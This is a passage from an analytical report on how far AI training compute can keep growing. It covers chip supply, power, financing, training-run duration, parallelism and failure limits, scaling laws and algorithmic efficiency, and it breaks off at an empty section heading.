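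The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Spending and chip quality account well for this rate. The largest cloud and internet companies have raised their capital spending about 1.7-fold a year and chip quality has improved 1.49-fold, which multiply to about 2.5. Some suppliers are growing much faster. Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled in one quarter, to 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The number of chips rose by only about 65%, and a shift to more powerful chips accounted for the rest.

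The total stock of chips tripled in 2025. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the stock will slow towards that rate.

The largest data centres are growing more slowly than training compute. Colossus 2, the largest known today, has 1.5 million H100-equivalents, and Meta's Hyperion is due to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. If no bigger site opens first, the largest data centre will have grown a little more than twofold a year, compared with fivefold for training compute. To keep to the fivefold trend, developers will have to use a larger share of a site for each run, train for longer or spread each run over several sites.

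A gigawatt site takes about 2.1 years to build. In that time, a developer that quadruples its compute every year reaches 18 times its present capacity, so it has to order most of its future hardware long before it knows how well its models will sell.

### Memory, packaging and power

AI chips need stacks of very fast memory next to the processor. Manufacturers mount both on a shared base in a step called advanced packaging. A shortage of processors, memory or packaging capacity can limit the number of finished chips, even if the other two are plentiful.

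Epoch AI calculates that memory accounts for 63% of the cost of AI chip components, up from 52% in early 2024. A memory shortage could explain the increase, but so could designers putting more memory on each chip. The supply of processors is vulnerable because most of the world's most advanced chip manufacturing is in Taiwan. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that new factories elsewhere may not do much to reduce its dependence on Taiwanese manufacturing in the foreseeable future.

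The supply of electricity limits where finished chips can be installed. OpenAI's data centres drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. OpenAI's computing capacity quadrupled each year while its power draw tripled, because newer chips do more computing per watt. OpenAI has forecast a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts for 2027. Its power draw would have to grow 2.5-fold a year to reach 12 gigawatts by the end of that year.

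Land is easy to find, but few sites have a large grid connection, permits and equipment on order. Anthropic and Fluidstack therefore used several developers at once, each of which already controlled such sites. In June 2026 the US energy regulator ordered six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centres and other large users, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). Some developers are arranging their own generation. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had agreed a $3.4 billion deal for gas-fired generators, but Reuters could not verify the report.

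### The two leading laboratories' share of world compute

OpenAI and Anthropic have been able to grow faster than the supply of chips because they started with a small share of it. In May 2026, Epoch AI worked out how long this could last. It put their combined share at 15–20% of operating compute at the end of 2025. In its illustration, the two start with 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's stock triples. Their share after t years is then

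share = 20% × (4/3)^t

which reaches 40% after about two and a half years and 80% after about five. A share cannot pass 100%, and this one would get there after 5.6 years. From then on, the two could grow only as fast as the world's stock.

The answer depends mostly on the gap between the two growth rates, as the other rows show.

| Starting share | The two laboratories | World stock | Years to 40% | Years to 80% |
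|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4-fold a year | 3-fold a year | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| 15% | 4-fold | 3-fold | 3.4 | 5.8 |
| 20% | 3-fold | 2.5-fold | 3.8 | 7.6 |
| 20% | 4-fold | 2.5-fold | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| 20% | 5-fold | 2.5-fold | 1.0 | 2.0 |

If growth in the world's stock of compute slows to the growth rate of chip sales, fourfold growth would have to end about two years earlier than in Epoch AI's illustration. Competition also brings that end closer, because the five leading developers may already hold close to half of the world's compute, so they cannot all double their share.

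In practice the slowdown should begin well before 80%. Google and Meta need many of their chips for advertising, search and cloud customers, and other users have multi-year contracts. The leading laboratories would have to outbid these users, and each further share of the chips would cost more. Rental prices rose 30% in early 2026, which may be an early sign of this. Epoch AI links the rise mainly to purchases by OpenAI and Anthropic.

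Even then, a developer could make its training runs larger by moving chips from serving users to training, especially if serving becomes more efficient. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. A developer could also give its final runs a larger part of the R&D budget. If training compute grew fivefold a year and the developer's total compute fourfold, a run's share of the total would grow only 1.25-fold a year, and a share of 5% would take about ten years to reach 50%.

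### Financing and production

In its August study of Anthropic's debt, Epoch AI concluded that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. Lenders had committed most of the money before Anthropic's revenue surged, and the company later became a much safer borrower. Chip market conditions support this conclusion for most of 2026. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that even record capital spending of nearly $700 billion was not buying enough compute to meet demand. Buyers had money and were bidding up the price of scarce compute, so supply was a tighter limit than financing.

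The August evidence is limited because it covers one fast-growing company, whose suppliers were willing to guarantee most of its debt for chips, and because it predates a change in the markets. By late October, shares had fallen sharply around the world as investors grew uneasy about debt-funded AI spending, and borrowing costs had risen, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic opens books on AI’s explosive growth and staggering costs* (2026). Investors who had valued Anthropic at about $2 trillion cut their valuation to $1.5 trillion within a week. The November price range implied a valuation of at most $1.02 trillion. Funding had become more expensive, but Anthropic could still expect to raise over $80 billion at that price.

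Broadcom and its financial partners want to use the same kind of debt to finance more than 20 gigawatts of chips by 2028. At the price of the first deal, that would take up to about $690 billion, 20 times as much. Guarantees on that scale could strain even Broadcom's credit.

Under the May argument, financing matters again once the leading laboratories can no longer take a larger share of the world's chips. Fourfold annual growth in their compute then requires fourfold growth in the total computing power of chips sold worldwide. Computing power per dollar improves 1.49-fold a year, so spending on chips would have to rise 2.7-fold a year, compared with about 1.7-fold now. It would grow from $1 trillion in 2027 to $2.7 trillion in 2028 and $7.2 trillion in 2029, about 6% of the world's 2025 economic output. Epoch AI considers such growth feasible only if AI starts to speed up the economy dramatically.

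Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle pay for most of the hardware, and they have little spare cash to build faster. In June, Epoch AI found that their combined capital spending was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they have to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares to speed up construction. If they held their spending flat instead, the world's stock of chips would still grow for years, but much more slowly than training compute has grown since 2020.

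## How long a run can last and how fast its steps can follow one another

A developer with enough money and chips still has to finish a run in a useful time. Leaving interruptions aside,

duration = number of steps × seconds per step

A run that takes a million steps in 90 days has an average of 7.8 seconds per step. At the speed Meta measured on 16,384 chips, the largest steps of Llama 3.1 405B took about 6.2 seconds. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of about 20 seconds per step on Meta's newer clusters, and a million steps at that rate would take 231 days. A developer can put more compute into a run by letting it last longer or by doing more arithmetic per second.

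### The best length for a run

A long run can lose to a shorter one that starts later. Suppose a developer has a fixed budget and wants the best possible model by a fixed date. Starting early gives the chips more time to work, while starting late lets the developer buy better chips and use better training methods. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, assumed that chips and methods improve at a steady rate g. What the run achieves by the deadline is then proportional to

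e^(g × delay) × duration

Each month of delay takes a month off the duration, and the best duration is 1/g.

Epoch AI has since updated the growth rates. It estimates that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, meaning that developers need a third as much compute for the same performance, and that computing power per dollar grows by a factor of 1.35. The combined growth rate is g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.40 a year, so the best duration for a run is 1/1.40 years, or 8.6 months. The interval is 6.1 to 14.2 months, mainly because algorithmic efficiency could be growing anywhere from twofold to sixfold a year.

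The formula also shows how much a developer loses by missing the optimum.

| Length of the run | Result at the deadline, relative to the best |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 67% |
| 6 months | 94% |
| 8.6 months | 100% |
| 12 months | 94% |
| 18 months | 70% |
| 24 months | 46% |

A year-long run loses only 6%, so 8.6 months is not a hard limit. The loss becomes serious at around a year and a half.

Epoch AI finds that the training time of frontier language models has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020 (90% interval 1.3 to 1.5), based on 38 models. On that trend, runs would reach the optimum length in about May 2027 (interval August 2025 to September 2029) and would last 12 months a year after that. An earlier version of the analysis, Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, assumed a one-year limit and used a different method, and estimated that runs would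 reach the limit around 2029.

Individual runs vary a lot around the trend. Projecting the trend back from May 2027 gives about two months for a typical frontier run in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. Training GPT-4 took 90 to 100 days, according to *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025).

### Chips and methods added during the run

Rising budgets give a developer another reason to wait. Epoch AI left them out of its 8.6-month estimate because it believes a developer can add newly bought chips to a run already under way. But a May 2026 addition to *The longest training run* shows that adding chips removes only part of the effect. It assumes the developer adds chips but keeps the training methods the run started with, so even the newest chips use old methods. At the growth rates from 2022, the optimal run length is then 10.2 months,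 compared with 1.2 years if budgets never rose and 6.5 months if they rose but the developer could not add chips.

With Epoch AI's newer rates, and with budgets growing 3.5-fold a year, the same formula gives about 6.4 months. The trend in training time would have reached that length in mid-2026.

The assumption of fixed methods is also too strict. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *The longest training run* argued that an existing run can benefit from upgrades nearly as much as a new one, except for major changes to the architecture or the data. Meta changed its mix of training data several times while pre-training Llama 3.1 405B. If a developer could apply every new method as soon as it appeared, the same reasoning would give an optimal run length of about 17 months. Real runs fall between fixed methods and immediate upgrades, since a developer can easily change the data midway but not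 the number of layers.

A more basic objection is that developers don't choose training lengths this way. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run* examined 95 past runs and found that the average run used a GPU model 2.5 years old, which roughly halved the computing power per dollar. Longer runs did not use worse chips, although they should have if developers faced the supposed trade-off. New chips come out only every year or two, so waiting a few months often brings no better hardware. Developers can also reuse their chips in later runs, so buying many for a short run is less wasteful.

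An Epoch AI researcher replied that developers mostly weigh the improvement from further training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late. He still expected a limit of about a year to hold as long as chips and methods keep improving at recent rates. Sevilla and colleagues had also argued that developers need not calculate the optimum for it to matter, because whoever comes closest to it will tend to have the largest run.

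The longest of the 95 runs lasted six months. Slower projects can take longer, and the *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) estimates 215 days for an academic model with 40 billion parameters. The evidence supports a rough upper limit of about a year for developers in close competition, but not a precise optimum of 8.6 months.

### What happens to compute growth if durations stop rising

Epoch AI warns that an end to longer runs could slow compute growth, because training time has contributed about a third of the growth since 2018. That share comes from Epoch AI's older breakdown for frontier models of all kinds and doesn't fit the newer figures for language models. If compute grows fivefold a year and training time 1.4-fold, the share of training time is

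ln 1.4 / ln 5 = 21%

Even the most favourable ends of the two ranges, 1.5-fold growth in time and fourfold growth in compute, give only 29%.

If durations stopped rising and nothing else changed, compute would grow 3.6-fold a year (5 / 1.4) instead of fivefold. After two years, the largest run would use about half as much compute as on the fivefold trend. To stay on the trend, developers would have to increase the computing power used for each run fivefold a year.

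### Dividing a step among chips

More computing power speeds up a single run only if the chips can share the work of each step. Lee calculates that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta data centre could complete 23 runs the size of GPT-4's side by side in a month. Using the whole data centre to finish one such run in 1.3 days would be much harder. If the run had 300,000 steps, the data centre would have to complete a step every 0.4 seconds.

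Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* describes several ways of dividing the work, which developers use in combination. Data parallelism splits the batch among copies of the model, which need to communicate only once per step. In tensor parallelism, several chips each hold part of the same layer and must combine their results after every one or two matrix multiplications. This requires very fast links, so developers usually keep it within a small group of closely connected chips.

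Pipeline parallelism gives each group of chips a different set of consecutive layers, and the data moves from one group to the next as on an assembly line. To keep the later groups from waiting, the software cuts the batch into pieces called microbatches. With a simple schedule, the share of time that chips stand idle is

idle share = (stages − 1) / (stages − 1 + microbatches)

With 8 pipeline stages and a single microbatch, chips are idle 87.5% of the time. With 32 microbatches, idle time falls to 18%, and newer schedules can remove nearly all of it. Mixture-of-experts models also allow expert parallelism, which puts different experts on different chips.

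When a training run combines several kinds of parallelism, the number of chips is the product of their degrees. Falcon-180B's training used 64-way data, 8-way pipeline and 8-way tensor parallelism, for a total of 64 × 8 × 8 = 4,096 chips. Combining methods requires less communication than splitting the work 4,096 ways with any one of them.

Dividing a fixed batch among more chips already lowers their utilization slightly. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that utilization fell from 43% to 41% when Meta went from about 8,000 to 16,000 GPUs, because each group of chips had less of the batch to work on.

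### Why smaller pieces of work waste chips

*Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) calculates how far this division can go. A chip can do arithmetic much faster than it can fetch numbers from memory. Multiplying two d × d matrices takes about 2d³ operations but only 3d² memory reads and writes. Halving d cuts the arithmetic eightfold but the data movement only fourfold, so below some size the chip spends most of its time waiting for data. For an H100 working with 8-bit numbers, that size is about 900 rows and columns.

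Larger training runs push developers to split the work into smaller pieces. Under the Chinchilla rule, training compute grows with the square of the number of parameters, while the work in one layer on one batch grows only roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. To finish in the same time, a developer has to add chips faster than this work grows, so each chip gets less of it. Communication between chips also becomes a problem, because each chip does less arithmetic between exchanges of data.

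The two researchers simulated training on up to millions of GPUs and searched for the fastest way to divide the work. For a three-month run of a dense model on H100s, they found that utilization drops below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain once the run reaches about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. That is 40 times the estimated compute for Grok 4, and training runs would reach it in late 2027 if compute grew fivefold a year from Grok 4. Larger runs would still be possible, but each extra chip would add less. On the older A100, utilization drops at a slightly larger scale, 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, because the H100 improved on the A100's arithmetic speed more than on its memory and network connections.

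These results are theoretical and assume idealised chips that never fail. The simulation also assumes that a mixture-of-experts model spreads its tokens evenly among the experts. Both assumptions make the limits too high, although better training methods could raise them.

### The minimum time for a step

Adding chips at poor utilization still makes a run faster, up to a point. The layers of a model must run in order, and however many chips share a layer, its matrix multiplications and the communication after them take some minimum time. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph put this latency at about 9 microseconds. Epoch AI's example has a model with 120 layers, each with two matrix multiplications in the forward pass and the same number of stages in the backward pass. The shortest possible step is then

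4 × 120 × 9 microseconds = 4.3 milliseconds

Three months would allow about 1.8 billion such steps. With 4 million tokens per step, the run could process about 7 × 10¹⁵ tokens, enough to train a model with nearly 400 trillion parameters at 20 tokens per parameter. This training would use about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, and adding chips could not raise that total within the three months.

Current training is far from this limit. Llama 3.1 405B's largest steps took over 1,400 times as long as 4.3 milliseconds. Cost would also stop a developer first. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that even 10³⁰ FLOP would cost over a trillion dollars at 2024 rental prices.

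Training smaller models for longer makes a run reach the latency limit with less compute, because more of the compute goes into steps that have to follow one another. At 100 tokens per parameter instead of 20, the run in the example would reach the limit with a fifth of the compute.

### Larger batches, fewer layers and faster connections

In the simplified version of the model, both limits are proportional to

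(batch size × duration / number of layers)²

Doubling the duration, doubling the batch size or halving the number of layers therefore quadruples the compute at which each limit applies. A run of 8.6 months instead of three would raise both limits about eightfold.

Batch size is the most promising of these. In the main simulation, the critical batch size grew only with the sixth root of training compute. When Epoch AI instead had it grow with roughly the square root of the amount of data, as Zhang and colleagues had measured, the slowdown moved from 2 × 10²⁸ to about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. An even steeper rule from DeepSeek moved it to 3 × 10³³, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider rather optimistic. The Cerebras experiments have since supported the square-root rule, though at far smaller scales.

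DeepSeek-V4-Pro's batch of 94 million tokens is about 24 times the 4 million in the simplified calculation, which alone would raise the limits more than 550-fold. But the model is sparse, so each expert processes only a small part of the batch. The formula for sparse models divides the limits by the ratio of total to active parameters, which is 33 for this model, leaving a gain of about 17-fold. This figure is rough because the formula assumes that each token goes to only one expert.

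Wider models with fewer layers can do more work in parallel, but Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found little research on how much performance a model loses when a developer removes layers and widens the rest.

Their simulations of better hardware show that bandwidth (the amount of data a connection carries per second) and latency have to improve together. The figures are for dense models and three-month runs.

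| Hardware | Utilization falls below 80% at |
|---|---|
| H100s with standard connections | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| All latencies cut tenfold | 1 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Nvidia's fastest links between all chips | 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Both | 5 × 10³¹ FLOP |

Together, the two changes give a 2,500-fold gain, compared with 5-fold and 20-fold when made separately. But the combination may be unrealistic, because latency has improved more slowly than any other relevant property of these chips since 2017.

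### Failures in long runs

In ordinary training, every step needs every chip, so a single failure can stop the whole run. During 54 days of pre-training Llama 3.1 405B, Meta recorded 47 planned interruptions and 419 unplanned ones. It attributed about 78% of the unplanned interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of them, or 35% (Meta's table lists 30.1%). Meta still spent over 90% of the time on useful training. Software handled nearly all the interruptions, and engineers had to intervene significantly only three times.

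Failures per chip have become less frequent than in some early runs. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) cites over 40 interruptions in two weeks for Meta's OPT-175B model. Salpekar and colleagues report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day for a later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs, and estimate a failure every 18 minutes with 100,000 GPUs. The last two columns of the table below are calculated from these figures, assuming eight GPUs per server.

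| Run | GPUs | Interruptions per 1,000 GPUs per day | Average time between interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | 992 | At least 2.9 | At most 8.4 hours |
| Llama 3.1 405B, unplanned only | 16,384 | 0.47 | 3.1 hours |
| Later Meta job | About 32,000 | 0.29 | 2.6 hours |
| Meta's estimate | 100,000 | 0.80 | 18 minutes |

The estimate for 100,000 GPUs implies almost three times as many failures per GPU as the job on 32,000. New hardware may explain some of the difference, since the Salamandra team also found that a brand-new cluster was more likely to contain faulty GPUs. At the failure rate of the 32,000-GPU job, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have a failure about every 50 minutes.

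This difference matters because restarting takes longer on a larger cluster. In Meta's tests, setting up the connections between GPUs took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000. The whole restart took up to 10 minutes. If each restart takes 10 minutes, a run that fails every 18 minutes has only 44% of its time left for training, compared with 80% for a run that fails every 50 minutes. These figures don't count the time spent repeating lost steps.

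Salpekar and colleagues reduced the time lost to failures by dividing the cluster into 10 to 20 groups, each with its own copy of the model. When a GPU fails, its group drops out and the others continue with a smaller batch. Once repaired, the group copies the current model from a healthy one, contributes a gradient of zero to the step in progress, and then rejoins. In a test with 98,000 GPUs, this cut the stall after a failure to 3 minutes, which would raise useful time from 44% to 80%. At those rates, a 90-day run with 20-second steps would complete about 311,000 steps instead of 171,000. The team found no meaningful loss of model quality, but it extrapolated this from a test on only 256 GPUs.

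Other estimates for very large clusters are less reliable. *MCCL* (2026) cites a calculation that if each network link lasted five years on average, link failures alone would stop a job on 100,000 GPUs within half an hour. Meta attributes only 5% of the interruptions on 32,000 GPUs to switches and cables, so its links apparently failed much less often than the calculation assumes.

A few bad machines often cause many of the problems. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), on a cluster of 504 Nvidia B200 GPUs, reports that 3 of its 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators excluded a server from training. Removing such machines early helps, and many other faults don't require new hardware. *Leto* (2026) cites data from 19 large jobs at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, in which restarting on the same machines resolved 22.7% of failures. But it also cites a study in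 which H100s had 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per GPU as A100s, possibly because H100s have more memory.

Chips that produce wrong results without reporting an error are harder to deal with. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites Google's estimate that this happened every week or two during Gemini's training. On Meta's 32,000 GPUs, wrong or invalid numbers caused 37 interruptions. Engineers traced these to seven servers after investigations that lasted from hours to days. In one case, the values of 32 neighbouring parameters in a 2-trillion-parameter model suddenly jumped by more than 10 million.

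Some interruptions are deliberate. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) counts 9,582 manual restarts in three months across all the company's language-model training jobs, mostly to improve the code or test new settings. ByteDance still kept one job on 9,600 GPUs doing useful training for 97% of a three-month period, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). Well-run jobs on up to 32,000 GPUs have therefore lost less than a tenth of their time to failures. On 100,000 GPUs or more, the time lost depends much more on how quickly the run can recover.

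### Training across several buildings and sites

If no single data centre is large enough for a run, a developer has to spread it over several sites. Data parallelism suits this best, because the copies of the model need to exchange gradients only once per step.

Meta already trains across neighbouring buildings because a cluster of over 100,000 GPUs does not fit in one. Communication between GPUs in different buildings has 30 times the latency of communication within a rack, so Salpekar and colleagues keep each copy of the model within one building and send only gradients between buildings, mostly while the chips are still computing the backward pass. Epoch AI reports that Google trained Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across multiple clusters, but does not say how far apart the clusters were or how much efficiency the companies lost.

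Between distant sites, the capacity of the connection is likely to matter more than the delay. A signal crosses 1,000 kilometres of optical fibre in about 5 milliseconds, which is short compared with a 20-second step. But with the usual method of combining gradients, each copy of the model has to receive about two numbers per parameter in every step. For a model with 2 trillion parameters and two bytes per number, that is 8 terabytes. Receiving it within 20 seconds requires 3.2 terabits per second for each copy, and halving the time per step would double that.

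## How far more compute raises capability

If money, chips or communication delays slow the growth of training compute, the effect on AI depends on how much additional compute improves models. Researchers can predict fairly well how much it lowers loss. They know much less about how lower loss affects performance on the tasks people care about, because compute has grown alongside better methods and data.

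### What ten times the compute does to the loss

In the Chinchilla formula, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, more compute can reduce only the last two terms, the reducible loss. If a developer always divides compute C between parameters and tokens in the best way, both terms shrink at the same rate:

L − E ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β))

With Hoffmann and colleagues' original constants, the exponent is −0.155, so ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by 30% (10^−0.155 ≈ 0.70). With the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues refitted, the exponent is −0.178 and the cut is 34%. Moving both exponents among the refitted constants by one standard error changes the cut only to 32% or 35%.

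The table starts from the best of the three hypothetical runs described earlier, which has 45 billion parameters and 890 billion tokens, and uses the refitted constants. The last column is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model assigns to the correct tokens.

| Compute (FLOP) | Reducible loss | Total loss | Probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 × 10²³ | 0.184 | 2.001 | 13.5% |
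| 2.4 × 10²⁴ | 0.122 | 1.939 | 14.4% |
| 2.4 × 10²⁵ | 0.081 | 1.898 | 15.0% |
| 2.4 × 10²⁶ | 0.054 | 1.871 | 15.4% |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.817 | 16.2% |

Halving the reducible loss takes about 49 times as much compute, or 88 times with the original constants. A 49-fold increase takes 2.4 years if compute grows fivefold a year, or 5.6 years if it doubles each year.

These figures extrapolate well beyond the runs used to fit the formula. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of over 50 papers on scaling laws, warns that choices in training and curve fitting can significantly change the conclusions. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) is more reassuring, but it mainly concerns how to divide a budget between model and data, not how much a larger budget helps. In one comparison in *Skaling* (2026), the Chinchilla formula predicted distant runs almost as well as a newer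 formula when both were fitted to all the runs. With only some of the runs, its error was about six times as large.

### Why steady progress can look fast or slow

The loss is an average over every token, and most tokens have little to do with whether a model can solve a hard problem. A small change in the loss can therefore accompany a large change in performance on some task, or no change.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. They assumed that a model's score depends on the gap between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty:

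score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

This is an S-shaped curve that reaches 50% when capability equals difficulty. In three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with one set of methods, capability rose by an average of 0.39 units for every tenfold increase in compute. On a hypothetical benchmark with a slope of 5, a family that starts two tenfold increases in compute below the benchmark's difficulty would score as follows.

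| Compute | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2% | 13% | 50% | 87% | 98% |

Each tenfold increase in compute raises capability by the same amount, but the second adds 37 points to the score and the fourth adds only 11. A developer would underestimate the gains from more compute after seeing only the first two scores, and would think scaling had stopped working after seeing only the last two.

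Small gains in reliability also produce large gains on long tasks. If a model must get 100 steps right in a row, raising its reliability on each step from 98% to 99% lifts its success rate from 13% to 37%. Halving the errors again, to reach 99.5%, lifts it to 61%.

### Trends in capability

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies Ho and colleagues' method to newer data and uses a scale with larger numbers. Epoch AI finds that the highest ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with about 6 points a year for models that do not reason at length before answering.

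Ho and colleagues date the acceleration to April 2024, when the yearly gain rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units on their scale. Their test is unreliable by itself, since it also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that had none. But every model that set a new record after October 2024 was a reasoning model, which suggests that reasoning models caused the acceleration.

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. This length, called the time horizon, doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and possibly every four months from 2024. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The best models had reached that level by then, so it is unclear whether the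 faster trend has continued.

Both trends combine the effect of compute with the effects of everything else that changed in the same years, including better training data, RL and longer reasoning when the model is used. These other effects can be large. GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but scored 0.56 units higher. A gain that size would have taken about 28 times as much compute with the Llama families' methods held fixed.

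A simple comparison of capability with compute across all models overstates the effect of compute, because models trained with more compute are mostly newer and benefit from better methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) made such a comparison and found that capability rose by about 15 ECI points for each tenfold increase in compute, or about 6.5 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute.

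Comparing models within a family avoids much of this problem. Judging by how fast scores on the two scales have risen since 2024, one unit on Ho and colleagues' scale equals roughly 20 ECI points. Their figure for the Llama models is therefore only about 8 ECI points for a tenfold increase in compute.

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) compared models within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families and found that the time horizon grows in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.454. They measured the Llama models on METR's tasks, less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred the rest from benchmark scores.

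| Measure | Models compared | Effect of ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Reducible loss | Chinchilla experiments | 30–34% lower |
| ECI | All models | 15 points higher |
| ECI | Within three Llama families | About 8 points higher |
| Time horizon | Within Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 | 2.8 times as long |
| Time horizon | Within three Llama families, converted from capability | 4.2 times as long |

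Based on Whitfill and colleagues' figure, fivefold growth in compute would by itself double the time horizon about every 11 months. Compute would then account for about 60% of the trend if the time horizon doubles every seven months, and about 35% if it doubles every four.

### Estimates of algorithmic efficiency

Researchers express the contribution of better methods and data as algorithmic efficiency. Multiplying it by actual compute gives effective compute, the amount of compute the old methods would have needed for the same result.

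| Estimate | Gain a year | Range | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) | 3-fold | – | Pre-training, 2012–2023 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5-fold | 2 to 37 | All training, from time horizons |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 1 to 50 | All training, from benchmark scores |
| Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* | 10-fold | 2 to 50 | All training, an informed guess |
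| MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) | 16- to 60-fold | – | Catching up with earlier models, 2023–2025 |

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* also cites a figure of about 3-fold, from a study of open models and their prices, and a guess of about 4-fold by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

Much of the spread arises because the effect of compute is hard to separate from that of methods. Ho and colleagues first measured how much capability rises with compute inside a model family, then subtracted that from the overall trend and attributed the rest to methods. They estimated a yearly gain from methods of 4- or 5-fold using the older Llama families, but 20-fold using Llama 3.1, where compute seemed to help less. They doubt the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to leave it out.

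MIRI's estimate tracks the smallest amount of compute needed to reach a capability level that other models may already have passed. Developers can reach such a level with little compute by training on the output of a stronger model, which is called distillation. One early distilled model, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute. A developer at the frontier has no stronger model to distill, so this catch-up rate is weak evidence of how fast the frontier can advance.

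If compute and efficiency grow independently, their growth rates multiply. The last column gives compute's share of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale.

| Efficiency gain a year | Effective compute with fivefold compute growth | Share from compute |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 15-fold a year | 59% |
| 6-fold | 30-fold a year | 47% |
| 10-fold | 50-fold a year | 41% |
| 60-fold | 300-fold a year | 28% |

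By most of these estimates, compute and efficiency have each contributed roughly half of the progress. If growth in compute slowed but efficiency kept improving at the same rate, the effect on progress would be limited.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, give a reason to doubt that it would. They tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023 that the older threefold estimate implies. They removed one improvement at a time from a small transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed.

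Most of the improvements cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the move from LSTMs to transformers, cut it by a factor of 7.9, although multiplying the separate savings would give 21.7. The total stayed below 100 even after adding published estimates for better data, tokenizers and mixture-of-experts designs.

The team then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes. The advantage of the transformer grew with scale, from 7.9-fold at a weak level of performance to 29-fold at a stronger one. Extending the two curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, gives these savings:

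| Change | Compute saved |
|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352-fold |
| Chinchilla's balance of model size and data instead of Kaplan's | 3.7-fold |
| All other improvements | 2.6-fold |
| Total | About 3,400-fold |

The first two changes save more at larger scales, and they make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. In this account, much of the progress that seemed to come from many new ideas came from using more compute with two old ones. The efficiency of a mixture-of-experts transformer has grown about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, only because developers trained larger models, and has not grown relative to an ordinary transformer.

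This evidence has a serious weakness, because the largest LSTM in the experiments had about 20 million parameters and, as Epoch AI points out, the team extrapolated across roughly five orders of magnitude of compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had found almost no sign that methods change how steeply performance improves with scale, though it relied on published models instead of controlled experiments. Gundlach and colleagues themselves found no such change when they compared early and modern transformers, so the improvements to transformers between 2017 and 2023 seem to help about equally at any scale.

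The study also covers only the period before reasoning models. According to Epoch AI, capabilities improved in the year to early 2026 even though training compute grew little, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

Even so, the result weakens the case for simply multiplying the two growth rates. If some methods help only in large runs, slower compute growth also reduces the gains from them. It could also keep researchers from finding these methods, since a method that looks useless in a small experiment may be valuable in a large one. Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the improvements that help most at scale also take the most compute to find and validate.

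Developers might respond to a long shortage of compute by looking for different methods. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found methods suited to large runs because they expected to do larger runs. In a shortage, they would have more reason to look for methods that improve small runs.

### Models of a compute slowdown

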